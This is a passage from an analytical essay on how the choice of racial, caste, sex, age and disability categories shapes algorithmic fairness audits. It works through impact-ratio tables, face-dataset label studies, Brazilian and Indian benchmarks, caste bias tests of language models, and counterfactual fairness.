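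The COMPAS analysis also relied on the data available, which were the sheriff's race labels, and it remains unclear how these were assigned. If officers recorded some Hispanic defendants as white, the comparison between Black and white defendants is affected, because the error rate for white defendants includes those Hispanic defendants. Statisticians who reanalyse the file cannot tell what share of the white group they make up, because the file contains only the officers' final labels.

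The study by Abdu and colleagues covers one conference, its counts stop in 2020, and many of the papers propose methods instead of auditing a product. Abdu and colleagues do not claim that it represents the wider field, and commercial auditors may behave differently. Still, it shows that premise 2 needs amending. The papers draw on a local scheme, since Black and white appear wherever a paper names more than two races, and Abdu and colleagues trace the prominence of those two categories to American history. But researchers chose among many possible sets of groups, usually without saying why, and the choice can decide whether a system passes an audit.

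### The same decisions in different groups

In the original hiring example, the program selected 300 of 500 applicants from A, 135 of 300 from B and 120 of 200 from C. Suppose that B consists of two smaller groups, B1 and B2. The program selected 35 of the 100 people in B1 and 100 of the 200 in B2. An auditor could group the same 1,000 decisions in several ways:

| Groups compared | Selection rates | Impact ratios below 1 | Four-fifths rule |
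|---|---|---|---|
| A; everyone else | 60%; 51% | 0.85 for everyone else | Pass |
| B; everyone else | 45%; 60% | 0.75 for B | Fail |
| A; B; C | 60%; 45%; 60% | 0.75 for B | Fail |
| A; B1; B2; C | 60%; 35%; 50%; 60% | 0.58 for B1, 0.83 for B2 | Fail for B1 only |

If A stands for white applicants and B for Black ones, the first row is the white/non-white scheme that three of the FAccT papers used, and the second is the Black/non-Black scheme that two others used. The program passes under the first scheme because C's good results offset B's poor ones. An auditor who also ran a significance test would have reason to look further, since the nine-point gap is nearly three standard errors, but the test would not show that the whole gap comes from B.

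The last row changes what the company should investigate. With three groups, the problem seems to affect everyone in B, but with four, most of it affects B1, whose members are little more than half as likely to be selected as members of A. B2 passes, but its selection rate is still ten points below A's, so passing does not show that the program treats B2 well.

The rule for people of mixed ancestry can matter as much as the list. Suppose another program considers 700 applicants. It selects 240 of the 400 whose parents both belong to A, 90 of the 200 whose parents both belong to B, and 55 of the 100 who have one parent from each. Abdu and colleagues mention three rules that a researcher could justify, and a separate category makes a fourth:

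| Rule for the 100 mixed applicants | Rate for A | Rate for B | Impact ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 60.0% | 45.0% | 0.75 |
| Give them their own category | 60.0% | 45.0% | 0.75 |
| Count them only in B | 60.0% | 48.3% | 0.81 |
| Count them in both A and B | 59.0% | 48.3% | 0.82 |

The program fails under two of the rules and passes under the other two. Counting mixed applicants only in B amounts to hypodescent, and here it hides the poor results of applicants with two parents from B. Because 21 of the 24 papers did not state their rule, their readers could not have known which row of such a table the reported results matched.

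### The case for fixing the categories in advance

These examples support fixing the list of groups in advance, though they might also seem to support letting auditors draw groups to suit each case. A company that wanted a good result could report the comparison between A and everyone else, and every number would be correct. The seven categories in New York's examples can be merged into two or more groups in 876 ways, including leaving all seven separate. A fixed list prevents anyone from searching these versions for a convenient result.

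This argument supports committing to a list of categories in advance, whichever list is used. An auditor who thought the official categories were badly drawn could publish a different set before seeing any results and have the same protection.

The need to compare audits over time does favour a shared list. Suppose the company's next audit moves B1 out of B and into an "other" category that the auditor leaves out of the ratios. B now contains only B2, and B's ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.83. The company could claim to have fixed the problem, although the program has not changed and still rejects most applicants from B1. Readers can trust a trend only if the groups stay the same or someone recalculates the old figures with the new boundaries.

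Shared categories also let researchers combine data from different sources, which they must do to calculate a disease rate. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) gives the example of heart disease, which killed about 85,000 Black Americans and 520,000 white Americans in 2023. The death rate, which researchers calculate using each group's population, was 21% higher for Black people, although the counts alone make the disease look like a greater threat to white people. A hiring audit can calculate rates without the census because its denominator is the number of applicants in each group, but an audit of a system that acts on a whole city, such as software that directs police patrols, usually needs census data.

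Stable statistics can also correct assumptions about race. Grossi summarises an example from the journalist Paul Starr, who opposes dropping the census question. Economists found that death rates were rising among white Americans without a college degree. Without racial data, many people would have guessed that the rise was mostly among minorities.

Enforcement is another reason for a fixed list. A rule such as the four-fifths rule has no definite meaning until someone specifies which groups it applies to. If each employer could define the groups, complaints would begin with arguments about definitions. Wiessner notes that the EEOC and its state counterparts have used EEO-1 data for decades to investigate workers' complaints.

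Large categories also make results more reliable. OMB selected the largest groups in the population for its detailed categories because small samples make estimates less precise, make differences between groups harder to detect and put privacy at greater risk. In an impact ratio, small groups also produce false alarms. Suppose a fair program selects everyone with the same 60% chance, and an auditor compares a group of 25 with a very large group whose rate is 60%. The small group will fail the four-fifths rule if the program selects 11 or fewer of its members, which happens about 8% of the time. With eight such groups, the chance that at least one fails is

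$$1 - (1 - 0.078)^8 \approx 0.48$$

so a fair program would fail almost half the time. Talking Points Memo quotes an objection to the 2024 standards from the Center for Renewing America, a conservative think tank, which complains that finer categories generate more grievances. As a remark about audits that treat every ratio below 0.8 as proof of unfairness, it has some force. But the size of the group is what causes the false alarms, so the remedy is to report the uncertainty or collect more data. B1 has 100 members, and its gap of 25 points from A is more than four standard errors.

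### What a fixed list can hide

Mickel focuses on people whom broad categories hide. The 1997 standard counts people of Middle Eastern and North African descent as white, although many do not see themselves that way and their experience in the United States differs from that of people with European ancestry. If the data has no label for them, an auditor cannot check how a system treats them.

The effect goes beyond the hidden group. Suppose A is the white category in the hiring example and includes 100 applicants of Middle Eastern descent, of whom the program selected 40. It must then have selected 260 of the other 400, or 65%. Under the 2024 list, the auditor would separate the two:

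| Group | Selection rate | Impact ratio, 1997 list | Impact ratio, 2024 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, excluding Middle Eastern | 65% | 1.00 (as part of A) | 1.00 |
| Middle Eastern | 40% | 1.00 (as part of A) | 0.62 |
| B | 45% | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| C | 60% | 1.00 | 0.92 |

On the older list, the Middle Eastern applicants are counted in A, the group with the highest selection rate, although their own rate is the lowest. Moving them out raises A's rate, which lowers the ratios for B and C because each ratio is calculated against the highest rate. Redrawing one group's boundary can therefore change the results for groups whose own boundaries stay the same.

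Mickel makes a similar point about "Latinx", a gender-neutral term for people of Latin American descent, some of whom Americans see as Black and others as white. An auditor who treats it as a single racial category will not notice if a system works badly only for its darker-skinned members. "Asian" also combines groups with different experiences. Mickel cites research that found Americans of Chinese descent live longer than those of South Indian descent. Studies also differ in whom they include in a category, with some classing Filipinos as Asian and others as Hispanic.

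A fixed list can still be detailed. OMB's 2024 standard requires agencies to collect detailed groups by default, and any agency that wants different ones must choose groups that can be combined into the seven minimum categories. If the company recorded B1 and B2 separately, an auditor could publish ratios for both, along with B's ratio for comparison with earlier years. Recording Middle Eastern applicants separately would let the auditor calculate results under both the 1997 and the 2024 lists. Collecting this detail keeps most of the advantages of a fixed list, though applicants have to answer a longer question and the smallest groups still produce unreliable ratios.

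Mickel proposes a form called a CIRCSheet, on which the developers of a dataset or model record why they chose their racial categories and how they assigned people to them. Such a form would have settled the question that nobody could answer about COMPAS. It would not improve a poor list of categories, and developers could give the kind of reason that Abdu and colleagues found, such as that the data already used those categories. But readers could then see that nobody had chosen the categories with the audit in mind.

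### Sex, age and disability

The methods auditors use for race work with any variable that divides people into groups. Abdu and colleagues found that papers often treated race as interchangeable with other legally protected attributes, especially gender. Hanna and colleagues object that this obscures what is particular to each group's disadvantage. It also obscures how well a fixed list of categories works from one attribute to another.

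Age has a natural measure that race lacks. A date of birth gives everyone a definite age, and people in different countries would agree on it. The boundary between age groups is still arbitrary. Suppose a program selects 60% of applicants under 55 and 30% of those aged 55 or over, from a pool of 500 people under 40, 400 aged 40 to 54 and 100 aged 55 or over. Dividing the pool at 40 gives selection rates of 60% and 54%, an impact ratio of 0.90. Dividing it at 55 gives a ratio of 0.50. An auditor who divides at 40 misses serious discrimination, but anyone who has the birth dates can correct the mistake later. If the data records only "white" for race, an auditor cannot use it to separate Middle Eastern applicants from the rest of that group.

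Labels for sex are more stable than labels for race. In the youth survey that Saperstein and Penner studied, interviewers changed a respondent's recorded gender far less often than the person's race. For most applicants, the choice between the EEO-1's two categories, male and female, is clear enough, whereas many could reasonably hesitate between several races. The main problem with the sex categories is that the form has none for people who identify as neither, so a New York audit that follows it will provide little information about those applicants.

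This kind of audit works least well for disability. The category includes blindness, deafness, dyslexia, chronic pain and many other conditions that affect a program's results in very different ways. Suppose software scores recorded interviews by analysing speech, and 100 applicants have disabilities. It rejects all 10 who are deaf and selects 54 of the other 90, or 60%, the same rate as for applicants without disabilities. The selection rate for all disabled applicants is 54%, so the impact ratio is 0.90, which passes easily. An auditor could list deaf applicants separately, but a real pool may include only one or two, and a selection rate based on two people is nearly worthless. It would be better to test whether the software can score an interview in sign language at all.

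Disability can also begin or end during a person's life, and people who expect discrimination may not disclose it. Race presents the same problems to a different degree, since race labels change and some applicants decline to give one. The larger difference is that members of a racialized group often receive similar treatment, which gives the group's average some meaning. A deaf applicant and one with chronic pain may face entirely different obstacles, so the average of their results may not describe either applicant.

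## Whether one label means the same thing in different datasets and countries

An audit may accurately measure a program's unfairness in one city, but its findings may not hold elsewhere, partly because a label such as "Asian" can cover different kinds of people in different places. Researchers have tested this most directly with photographs of faces, because several widely used face datasets share a short list of racial labels.

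### Four datasets with the same labels

In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Khan and Fu (2021) studied FairFace, BFW, RFW and LAOFIW, four collections of photographs that researchers use to check face-analysis software for racial bias. All four label faces as Black, white, Asian (mainly East Asian) or South Asian. Most such labels record observed race, which annotators judge from the person's appearance in the photograph.

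Khan and Fu trained a classifier, a program that learns to assign labels from examples, on each collection. They reasoned that it would pick up whatever rules the annotators had followed, so comparing the classifiers would amount to comparing the rules. Each classifier learned from 80% of the faces in its collection. Khan and Fu then measured how often it reproduced the labels on the remaining 20% and on the other three collections:

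| Training collection | Faces | People | Accuracy on its own faces | Average accuracy on the other three | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFW | 20,000 | 800 | 90.3% | 72.2% | 20.0% |
| RFW | 40,573 | 11,400 | 93.0% | 80.8% | 13.1% |
| FairFace | 71,781 | 71,781 | 85.7% | 81.0% | 5.5% |
| LAOFIW | 9,906 | 9,906 | 80.9% | 76.5% | 5.4% |

Different rules for race probably do not explain all of this loss. BFW contains only 800 people, with about 25 photographs of each, so its classifier was trained on a narrow range of faces. Splitting such a dataset by photograph can also put the same person in both the training and test sets, which inflates the classifier's score on its own dataset. The FairFace classifier did slightly better on RFW (87.0%) than on FairFace itself, and the LAOFIW classifier did better on both BFW and RFW than on LAOFIW. These results would be very unlikely unless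 the datasets shared most of their rules for race.

To test whether conflicting rules explained the remaining disagreement, Khan and Fu split each collection into three parts and trained a new classifier on each part. If classifiers disagree only because they have seen too few faces, those trained on a third of a collection should disagree more. If the collections follow different rules, three classifiers trained on one collection should agree more than four trained on different collections.

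They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P$ is the share of pairs of classifiers that give a face the same label, averaged over all faces, and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. If four labels are equally common, $P_e$ is 25%, so classifiers that agree in 80% of pairs have a kappa of (0.80 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.73.

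On average, kappa was between 2.6% and 9.4% higher for classifiers from a single collection than for the four original classifiers, although each had only a third of the data. Khan and Fu take this as evidence of conflicting rules. The advantage is small, however, and the LAOFIW classifiers agreed with each other less than the mixed set did. The higher agreement could also come from the photographs, because the three parts of a collection share a source of images as well as their annotators' rules. Two classifiers trained without Ethiopian faces, for example, may make the same mistake about one. Khan and Fu write that each collection has "a substantially unique racial system", but they also conclude that all four categories transfer between collections, and the accuracy figures support that conclusion better.

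### Disputed faces and stereotypes

The four original classifiers agreed more about some labels than others. Average kappa was 0.78 for faces labelled Black, 0.73 for Asian, 0.65 for South Asian and 0.62 for white. The figure for white faces ranged from 0.44 in FairFace to 0.75 in LAOFIW.

BFW and RFW have several pictures of each person. Khan and Fu found that the classifiers gave some people the same label in almost every picture but repeatedly gave others conflicting labels, so bad photographs do not account for the disagreement. An auditor who used a different dataset would therefore move particular people from one group to another.

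Khan and Fu then collected faces from eight ethnic groups, two for each label, choosing pairs from places far apart:

| Ethnic group | Faces | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 34 | 0.96 |
| Filipino | 32 | 0.47 |
| Icelandic | 27 | 0.94 |
| Sardinian | 36 | 0.49 |
| Gambian | 46 | 0.89 |
| Ethiopian | 49 | 0.58 |
| Bengali | 47 | 0.70 |
| Balochi | 27 | 0.35 |

Khan and Fu infer that the labels encode stereotypes. They think the classifiers agree about who is Black because the datasets contain a narrow range of Black faces, and disagree about Ethiopians because the datasets contain few East Africans. They suggest that East Africans are scarce because most African Americans have West or Central African ancestors, so photographs taken mainly in the United States would seldom show anyone who looks Ethiopian.

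Each group has 27 to 49 faces, so the standard error of these scores is roughly 0.1. Chance could therefore explain the difference between Bengalis and Ethiopians, but not the one between Koreans and Balochis. The choice of pictures may also have affected the scores. Khan and Fu gathered them by hand from lists of public figures, ethnic festivals and the work of travel photographers, who may favour striking faces.

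Stereotypes are a plausible but unproven explanation for the pattern, which could also arise because human appearance changes gradually from place to place. Sardinia, Ethiopia and Balochistan lie closer to the borders between these four categories than Iceland, the Gambia and Korea do. Any division into four would produce disputed cases near the borders, even if the collections sampled every ethnic group fairly. Researchers could test the two explanations by adding Ethiopian faces, all labelled Black, to every collection. If the disagreement disappeared, missing faces would have caused it.

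An audit's result for a label depends on who is grouped under it in the dataset. Suppose a face-recognition program fails on 2% of Korean faces and 10% of Filipino ones. If the "Asian" faces in a test set are 90% Korean and 10% Filipino, the error rate for Asians is 2.8%. If the two groups are equal in number, it is 6%. Two auditors could test the same program under the same label, make no mistakes, and still have one report an error rate more than double the other's.

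Later studies fit the finding that some labels are more consistent than others. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), a small study, people chose one of six racial categories for computer-generated faces based on their first impression. They reliably recognised the Asian, Black and white faces but not the other three groups. Two annotators in *SynPAIN* (2025) agreed strongly about the race of faces that were also synthetic (a kappa of 0.92). Synthetic faces may be unusually easy to classify, since an image generator given a racial term is likely to produce a typical example.

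Researchers can also make labels look consistent by setting aside images that are hard to label. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) used several AI models to label people in a huge set of web images. It built balanced racial groups from images on which the models agreed, and put 16,676 images on which all the models disagreed into a separate "disagreement" set. Researchers can still study the disputed images, but an auditor who used only the agreed groups would learn little about how a system treats people whose race observers dispute.

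In *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories*, Neto, Damer and colleagues (2025) treated ethnicity as a continuous variable, so that a face could belong to a category to a greater or lesser degree. They trained more than 65 face-recognition models and found that balancing the training data on this scale consistently gave better results than having equal numbers of people in each category. Their method still begins with a list of ethnic categories, so it does not settle which categories to use.

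### American categories in Europe

An audit designed for one country can have the wrong categories, as well as the wrong sample, for another. Doh, Höltgen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that machine learning relies on rigid racial categories from the United States and that these suit Europe badly, because Europeans do not commonly use race categories. They also object that the categories leave out people of mixed ancestry and encourage the belief that races are natural kinds. *Position* recommends that researchers drop racial categories and work with affected communities to choose the traits that attract discrimination in each setting, such as skin tone, language or nationality.

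The US census has no category for the Roma, who are among the largest and most mistreated minorities in Europe. An auditor who used the census categories in Slovakia or Romania would probably count most Roma as white, in the same category as the people who discriminate against them.

People in Europe can be treated differently because of race even where the state has no official racial categories. A landlord in Lyon, for example, can turn away applicants who look North African. Doh and colleagues' argument is strong against importing the American list but weaker against using any racial categories at all, since a local list could include the groups that landlords and employers recognise.

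European law restricts audits by race but does not rule them out. The General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, prohibits organisations from processing data that reveal someone's racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is one exception, and national law can create others for research and statistics. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also allows developers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software, to process such data to find and correct bias. They may do so only if no other data would be sufficient, and they must follow strict safeguards and delete the data afterwards.

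An auditor with permission to process the data still needs categories, and the ones used in national statistics differ widely between countries. The British census has asked about ethnic group since 1991. Auerbach (2026) contrasts the long use of racial classification in the United States with its absence in France. In 2007 France's Constitutional Council ruled that studies of discrimination could not be based on race or ethnic origin, though they could use objective facts. French surveys commonly record where people and their parents were born.

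Parents' birthplace can stand in for race temporarily. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants in Lyon have North African ancestry, 120 through a parent born there and 80 only through grandparents. An employer who judges by appearance selects 30% of these 200 and 60% of the other 800. An auditor who classifies applicants by parents' birthplace finds a selection rate of 30% for the 120 and 57% for everyone else, so the impact ratio is 0.52, close to the true 0.50. The audit detects the discrimination but counts only 120 of the 200 people affected. In another generation, few applicants may have a parent born abroad, and the same audit could then miss the discrimination even if the employer's behaviour hadn't changed.

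In *How Fair is Software Fairness Testing?*, Barcomb, Licorish and colleagues (2026) extend the criticism from the categories to fairness testing as a whole. They argue that testers who measure demographic parity use Western groups, Western ideas of harm and datasets from Western settings, and then present the result as universal. They want datasets made for particular countries, and they want underrepresented communities to help define what counts as fair and to have the right to refuse a system.

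Barcomb and colleagues' paper argues a position without new data, and some of its objections apply to certain audits more than others. It objects that testers often treat the majority's results as the standard for everyone else, but New York's impact ratio compares each group with the one that has the highest selection rate. The paper's point about datasets has more support, and Khan and Fu's results show why the source of the photographs matters. But it is unclear whether a benchmark made for one country solves the problem or only adopts a different local scheme.

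### A Brazilian benchmark

*UFPR-PEs* (Diano, Biesseck and colleagues, 2026) presents a face recognition test built around Brazil's census categories: white, black, *parda* (brown), yellow and indigenous. In the 2022 census, 45.3% of the population was *parda*, 43.5% white and 10.2% black.

Even a country's own researchers can disagree about what an official category means. Diano and colleagues leave the Brazilian category *parda* untranslated because "mixed-race" implies something about ancestry. They hold that the category rests on appearance and social perception, so people with the same ancestors may properly choose different categories. *Assessing student's achievement gap between ethnic groups in Brazil* (2018), however, explains *pardo*, the masculine form, in terms of mixture between white, black and indigenous people.

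The benchmark uses the faces of politicians, who declare their race when they register as candidates. It has 70,861 official portraits and 547,519 frames from public videos of 5,103 of the same people. The task is to match each frame to the right portrait. Many of the videos are blurred or heavily compressed, and Diano and colleagues kept the poor frames because real systems have to deal with them. They tested one widely used type of face-recognition model:

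| Difficulty | Frames | Matched to the right portrait |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 240,085 | 99.97% |
| Medium | 280,008 | 98.97% |
| Hard | 27,426 | 19.10% |

On easy and medium frames, the model was nearly perfect for every racial group. On hard frames, it did best with white politicians, followed by black and *parda* politicians, whose results were very similar. It did worst with yellow and indigenous politicians. In another test, where the right portrait might be missing from the collection, accuracy was highest for the indigenous group and lowest for the yellow group. The indigenous group's ranking changed so much between tests that its results give little evidence of a stable disadvantage, and Diano and colleagues warn that some groups are underrepresented.

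They also advise readers to interpret racial gaps together with the difficulty of the images. This is good advice if difficulty comes from the camera, but they count a frame as hard when a face-recognition model gives it a low score for matching the person's portrait. Poor results on hard frames are therefore partly built into the definition. This is probably why the model did worse than chance on these frames when it had to judge whether two pictures showed the same person.

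The definition could also hide a racial gap. Suppose two groups have 1,000 frames each, and the model matches 99% of ordinary frames and 20% of hard ones in both groups. Because it performs worse on the second group's faces, it scores 150 of their frames as hard, compared with 50 for the first group. The groups have equal results within each level of difficulty, but overall the model matches 95% of frames from the first group and 87% from the second. An auditor should also report overall results, or measure difficulty by something that does not depend on the model, such as resolution and camera angle.

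Diano and colleagues prefer self-declared labels because these avoid annotators' errors, but they acknowledge that electoral quotas and public funding may influence what candidates declare. A face-recognition model also responds to a politician's face, not the declared label. Brazilians' own answers about their race often differ from interviewers' labels, so an observer would probably label many of the politicians differently. If the model's errors depend on appearance, these mismatches could shrink the measured gaps between groups.

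The benchmark still uses folk categories. It replaces an American scheme with the official version of a Brazilian one, which has far fewer terms than Harris recorded in his fieldwork. These categories are reasonable in a test for Brazil, where quota laws and research on inequality both use them.

Translating the results into American categories would lose information. Suppose a program fails on 2% of white faces and on 4% of both *parda* and black ones, in a sample that matches the 2022 census. An auditor who counted *parda* people as Black would find that Black people faced twice the error rate of white people. If the auditor counted them as white instead, the error rates would be 4% for Black people and 3% for white people, because the white group would now include the *parda* people, who are nearly half the population. A good result for *parda* politicians also would not show how the program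 treats Americans who tick "two or more races", since many of them have no African or indigenous ancestry.

### Caste in India

An American list of racial categories draws the boundaries in the wrong places for Brazil, and in India it can miss the most important division, which is caste. Caste is a system of ranked groups that people belong to by birth and usually marry within. Dalits, whom higher castes have treated as "untouchable", make up about 17% of India's population. The EEO-1 form counts everyone from the Indian subcontinent as Asian, so it does not distinguish Dalits from higher castes.

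Suppose an American company uses its hiring program in Mumbai and audits it by race. Of 1,000 applicants, 170 are Dalits, and the program selects 30% of them and 60% of everyone else. The auditor finds a single group, Asian, with a selection rate of 54.9%. Because there is no other group to compare it with, its impact ratio is 1.00. Sorting the same applicants by caste gives Dalits a ratio of 0.50.

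Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021), in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who work with marginalised Indian communities. They found that familiar ways of inferring a person's group often fail in India. Skin tone is a weaker guide to caste than to race in the West. Postcodes reveal less than in countries with a history of segregation, because slums and expensive houses often stand side by side. Surnames can reveal caste, religion or ethnicity, and employers have discriminated based on them.

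India's constitution also provides for reservations, which set aside places for Dalits, indigenous peoples and other disadvantaged groups. Sambasivan and colleagues propose these as a local basis for judging fairness. An auditor could check whether a program fills the reserved places, a test that has no counterpart in New York's rules. But Sambasivan and colleagues warn that adjusting the categories alone can be "window dressing" if half the population is offline and missing from the data, or if people harmed by a system have nobody to complain to.

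Researchers have since begun to test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for caste bias. In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhury and colleagues audited an older OpenAI model on caste and religion because earlier work had focused on race and gender. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) describes BharatBBQ, a set of questions adapted from an American test to cover 13 Indian categories, including caste, religion and tribal community.

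*ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) used some of these questions to test whether models stereotype people whose caste they can only infer. A question describes two people and asks, for example, which of them is a criminal, without giving enough information to decide, so the right answer is "unknown". The researchers hinted at caste without naming it, for example by saying that one person wears a *janeu*, a sacred thread associated with Brahmins, the highest caste.

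The bias score rises when a model answers instead of abstaining and when its answers follow the stereotype. Suppose it abstains on 20 of 100 questions, gives the stereotyped answer to 70 and the opposite answer to 10. Its score is

$$\frac{80}{100} \times \frac{70 - 10}{80} = 0.60$$

The average caste score for the eight models with publicly available weights was higher than their scores for age, region, religion or economic status. Adding instructions to be fair and five worked examples reduced the scores for most categories nearly to zero, but the caste score was still 0.23. The models were mostly small, and none was a leading system of late 2026. The caste clues also came from only 16 candidate sentences, which 10 people in India had checked, so the exact ranking of the categories is uncertain.

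Vedula and colleagues had planned to include race but dropped it because their annotators, recruited from around the world, did not agree on what any racial clue, such as blue eyes, meant. They might have agreed on better clues, but the result fits the idea that interpreting racial cues depends on local knowledge.

Models have also produced caste stereotypes without subtle clues. *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (Center for the Study of Organized Hate, 2026) reports that ChatGPT often completed the sentence "The sewage cleaner is" with "Dalit". MIT Technology Review found caste bias in both GPT-5 and Sora, OpenAI's video generator.

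A model that repeats stereotypes may still make fair decisions. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four language models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs and found little or no bias when they changed names associated with race, ethnicity or caste. They describe earlier Indian evidence as mixed. One study found that models shortlisted more applicants with dominant-caste names, while another found no significant effect in interview transcripts. Caste audits are useful even when they find no bias, because a race audit can neither detect caste bias nor rule it out.

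#### The limits of caste labels

Caste labels inferred from names are also less reliable in some parts of India than in others. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) tested whether models could infer politicians' official caste category from their names. In the state of Bihar, where many names include a caste surname, the best results reached 93.3% accuracy for Scheduled Castes, the official category for Dalits. Names in Rajasthan appeared to carry fewer consistent signs of caste. An auditor who relied on surnames would have more accurate labels in one state than in another, and could mistake that gap in accuracy for a difference in discrimination.

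*AmchiBias* (2026) tested five language models for stereotypes about groups in Goa, in both English and Konkani, the local language. In English, all five favoured stereotyped sentences about caste more than half the time, though the difference from half was statistically significant for only three. In Konkani, the rate fell to between 43.6% and 51.5% for three Indian models. One possible reason is that Konkani speakers have their own caste terms, such as *Chardo*, which differ from the labels common elsewhere in India. If so, a low rate may mean that a model does not know the terms rather than that it has no caste bias.

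Singh, Das and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Categories of Caste* to treating caste as a fixed category. They see it as a relation that people enforce in everyday life, for example when a family lets a lower-caste worker clean the toilet but not enter the kitchen. Local caste systems differ, and colonial surveys helped turn them into one administrative scheme for the whole country, though colonialism did not invent caste.

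Singh and colleagues generated 1,536 images with Google's Gemini, using 16 names that suggested a high caste, a low caste or no clear caste, or that had no surname. Many prompts put two people together, eating or praying, so the researchers could look for signs of hierarchy between them. They conclude that caste bias appears even without a clear caste marker. This depends on their interpretation of the pictures, but an impact ratio cannot show the kind of bias they describe, because a program could select Dalits and Brahmins at equal rates and still depict the Dalits as servants.

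An auditor who replaces race with caste still has to choose which categories to list, where to draw the boundaries between them and how to label them. Caste is useful in Mumbai because employers and neighbours treat people differently because of it.

### Categories that travel

One argument for common categories is that some of them have spread around the world. Auerbach describes race as a surprisingly modern idea. The Romans enslaved people from Africa, Asia and Europe, and a former slave could become a Roman. European empires and the Atlantic slave trade later carried racial hierarchies to many countries. Benthall and Haynes stress that racial categories are unstable, but they also cite research showing that people built them as unequal categories in numerous Latin American countries as well as in the United States. If an audit finds discrimination against Black applicants in New York,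 that is therefore a good reason to look for it in São Paulo, even though the category doesn't mark a biological division in either city.

This history spread the racial hierarchy more consistently than the boundaries between categories. Brazilians, like Americans, have ranked white above Black, but they have not applied hypodescent, the rule that assigns people of mixed ancestry to the lower-ranked group. A U.S. finding about "Black" applicants can suggest where to look for bias in Brazil, but the auditor still has to find out whom Brazilian employers see as Black.

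Migrants also bring social categories with them, so the American list of categories may be incomplete even for audits in the United States. Sambasivan and colleagues list caste discrimination in the technology industry among the harms they found, and one of their interviewees remarked that white technology workers do not understand caste well enough to notice it. If Indian managers in California favour applicants from their own caste, an audit by race will miss this just as it would in Mumbai.

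Khan and Fu call the spread of face datasets a form of "cultural export", because a program trained on them applies their racial labels wherever people use it. A face-recognition program trained on few dark-skinned faces may also fail on dark-skinned people in a country that has no concept of race. An auditor there would have good reason to borrow a category from the place where the developers gathered the data. To audit a program trained on local hiring decisions, the auditor would instead need the categories that local employers use.

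How much of a result carries over depends on the cause of the gap and on the detail in the data. An auditor who recorded Korean and Filipino faces separately, and found that a program failed on 2% of the Korean faces and 10% of the Filipino ones, could predict its error rate in a city where 80% of the people labelled "Asian" are Filipino and the rest are Korean. The rate would be 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2%, or 8.4%, provided that the cameras are similar and the program makes the same mistakes there. An auditor who recorded only "Asian" could not make this calculation. It also would not work for an employer's prejudice, because employers in the new city may treat Filipinos better or worse than employers in the old one did.

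## What an audit tests when it changes only a name or a race term

In a counterfactual audit, the auditor gives a system two inputs that are identical except for a name or a stated race, then compares the answers. If a program selects Greg and rejects Jamal on the same résumé, their qualifications can't explain the difference. This avoids the dispute that arose when the hiring program selected 60% of the applicants from A and 45% from B, where its defender could reply that more of A's applicants were suitable.

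The method comes from research on employers. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known example in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported in 2004 that they had randomly assigned white-sounding or Black-sounding names to résumés and sent them to employers. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks for interviews. A better résumé also helped applicants with white-sounding names more than those with Black-sounding names, so a study using only weak résumés would probably have found a smaller gap.

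American courts have reasoned about discrimination in a similar way. The computer scientist Judea Pearl supports his causal theory of discrimination with a ruling in which the test is whether an employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and "everything else had been the same" (Phenomenal World, 2019).

### Counterfactual fairness

*Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), by Matt Kusner and colleagues, turned this idea into a formal standard for software. A decision about a person is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. For an applicant from B, the standard is

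$$P(\hat{Y}_{G \leftarrow B}(U)=1 \mid X=x, G=B) = P(\hat{Y}_{G \leftarrow A}(U)=1 \mid X=x, G=B)$$

Here $X$ is what the application shows, such as test scores, and $U$ is the background factors that the researcher's causal model does not explain. The arrow means that the researcher sets the applicant's group in the causal model and works out what else would change. The left side is the applicant's chance of selection as a member of B, and the right side is the same applicant's chance as a member of A.

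Counterfactual fairness is a more demanding standard than a name swap. Suppose a law school's program admits everyone who scores at least 72 on an entrance test, and an applicant from group B scores 70. Changing the name on the application doesn't change the decision, so the program passes a name-swap audit. But suppose that, in the researcher's causal model, worse schooling lowers the scores of people in group B by five points. Under that model, the applicant would have scored 75 as a member of group A and been admitted, so the program is not counterfactually fair.

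The two methods hold different things constant, but both change race as if it were a single attribute, separate from everything else about the person.

### The objection that race is not separable

The legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann thinks name-swap studies rely on a mistaken account of race. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) discusses a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy puts on white make-up to find out how New Yorkers treat a white man. Name-swap studies follow the same logic, since they change a sign of race and leave the rest of the person alone. This would isolate race if race were nothing more than skin colour or a name. But those who see races as social kinds hold that slavery, segregation and unequal access to jobs created the categories and gave those signs their meaning. A sign of race can also change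 how people interpret everything else about an applicant, so two résumés that differ only in the name may not be equivalent.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, state the objection in terms of modularity. A causal model is modular if a researcher can change one part of it without changing the other causal links. Their example is a researcher who wants to know the effect of being Catholic while holding constant belief in papal infallibility and attendance at Sunday Mass. An individual Catholic may reject the belief and skip Mass. But the belief and the practice are part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, so they are not separate effects of being Catholic. If all Catholics gave them up, the word "Catholic" would mean something else.

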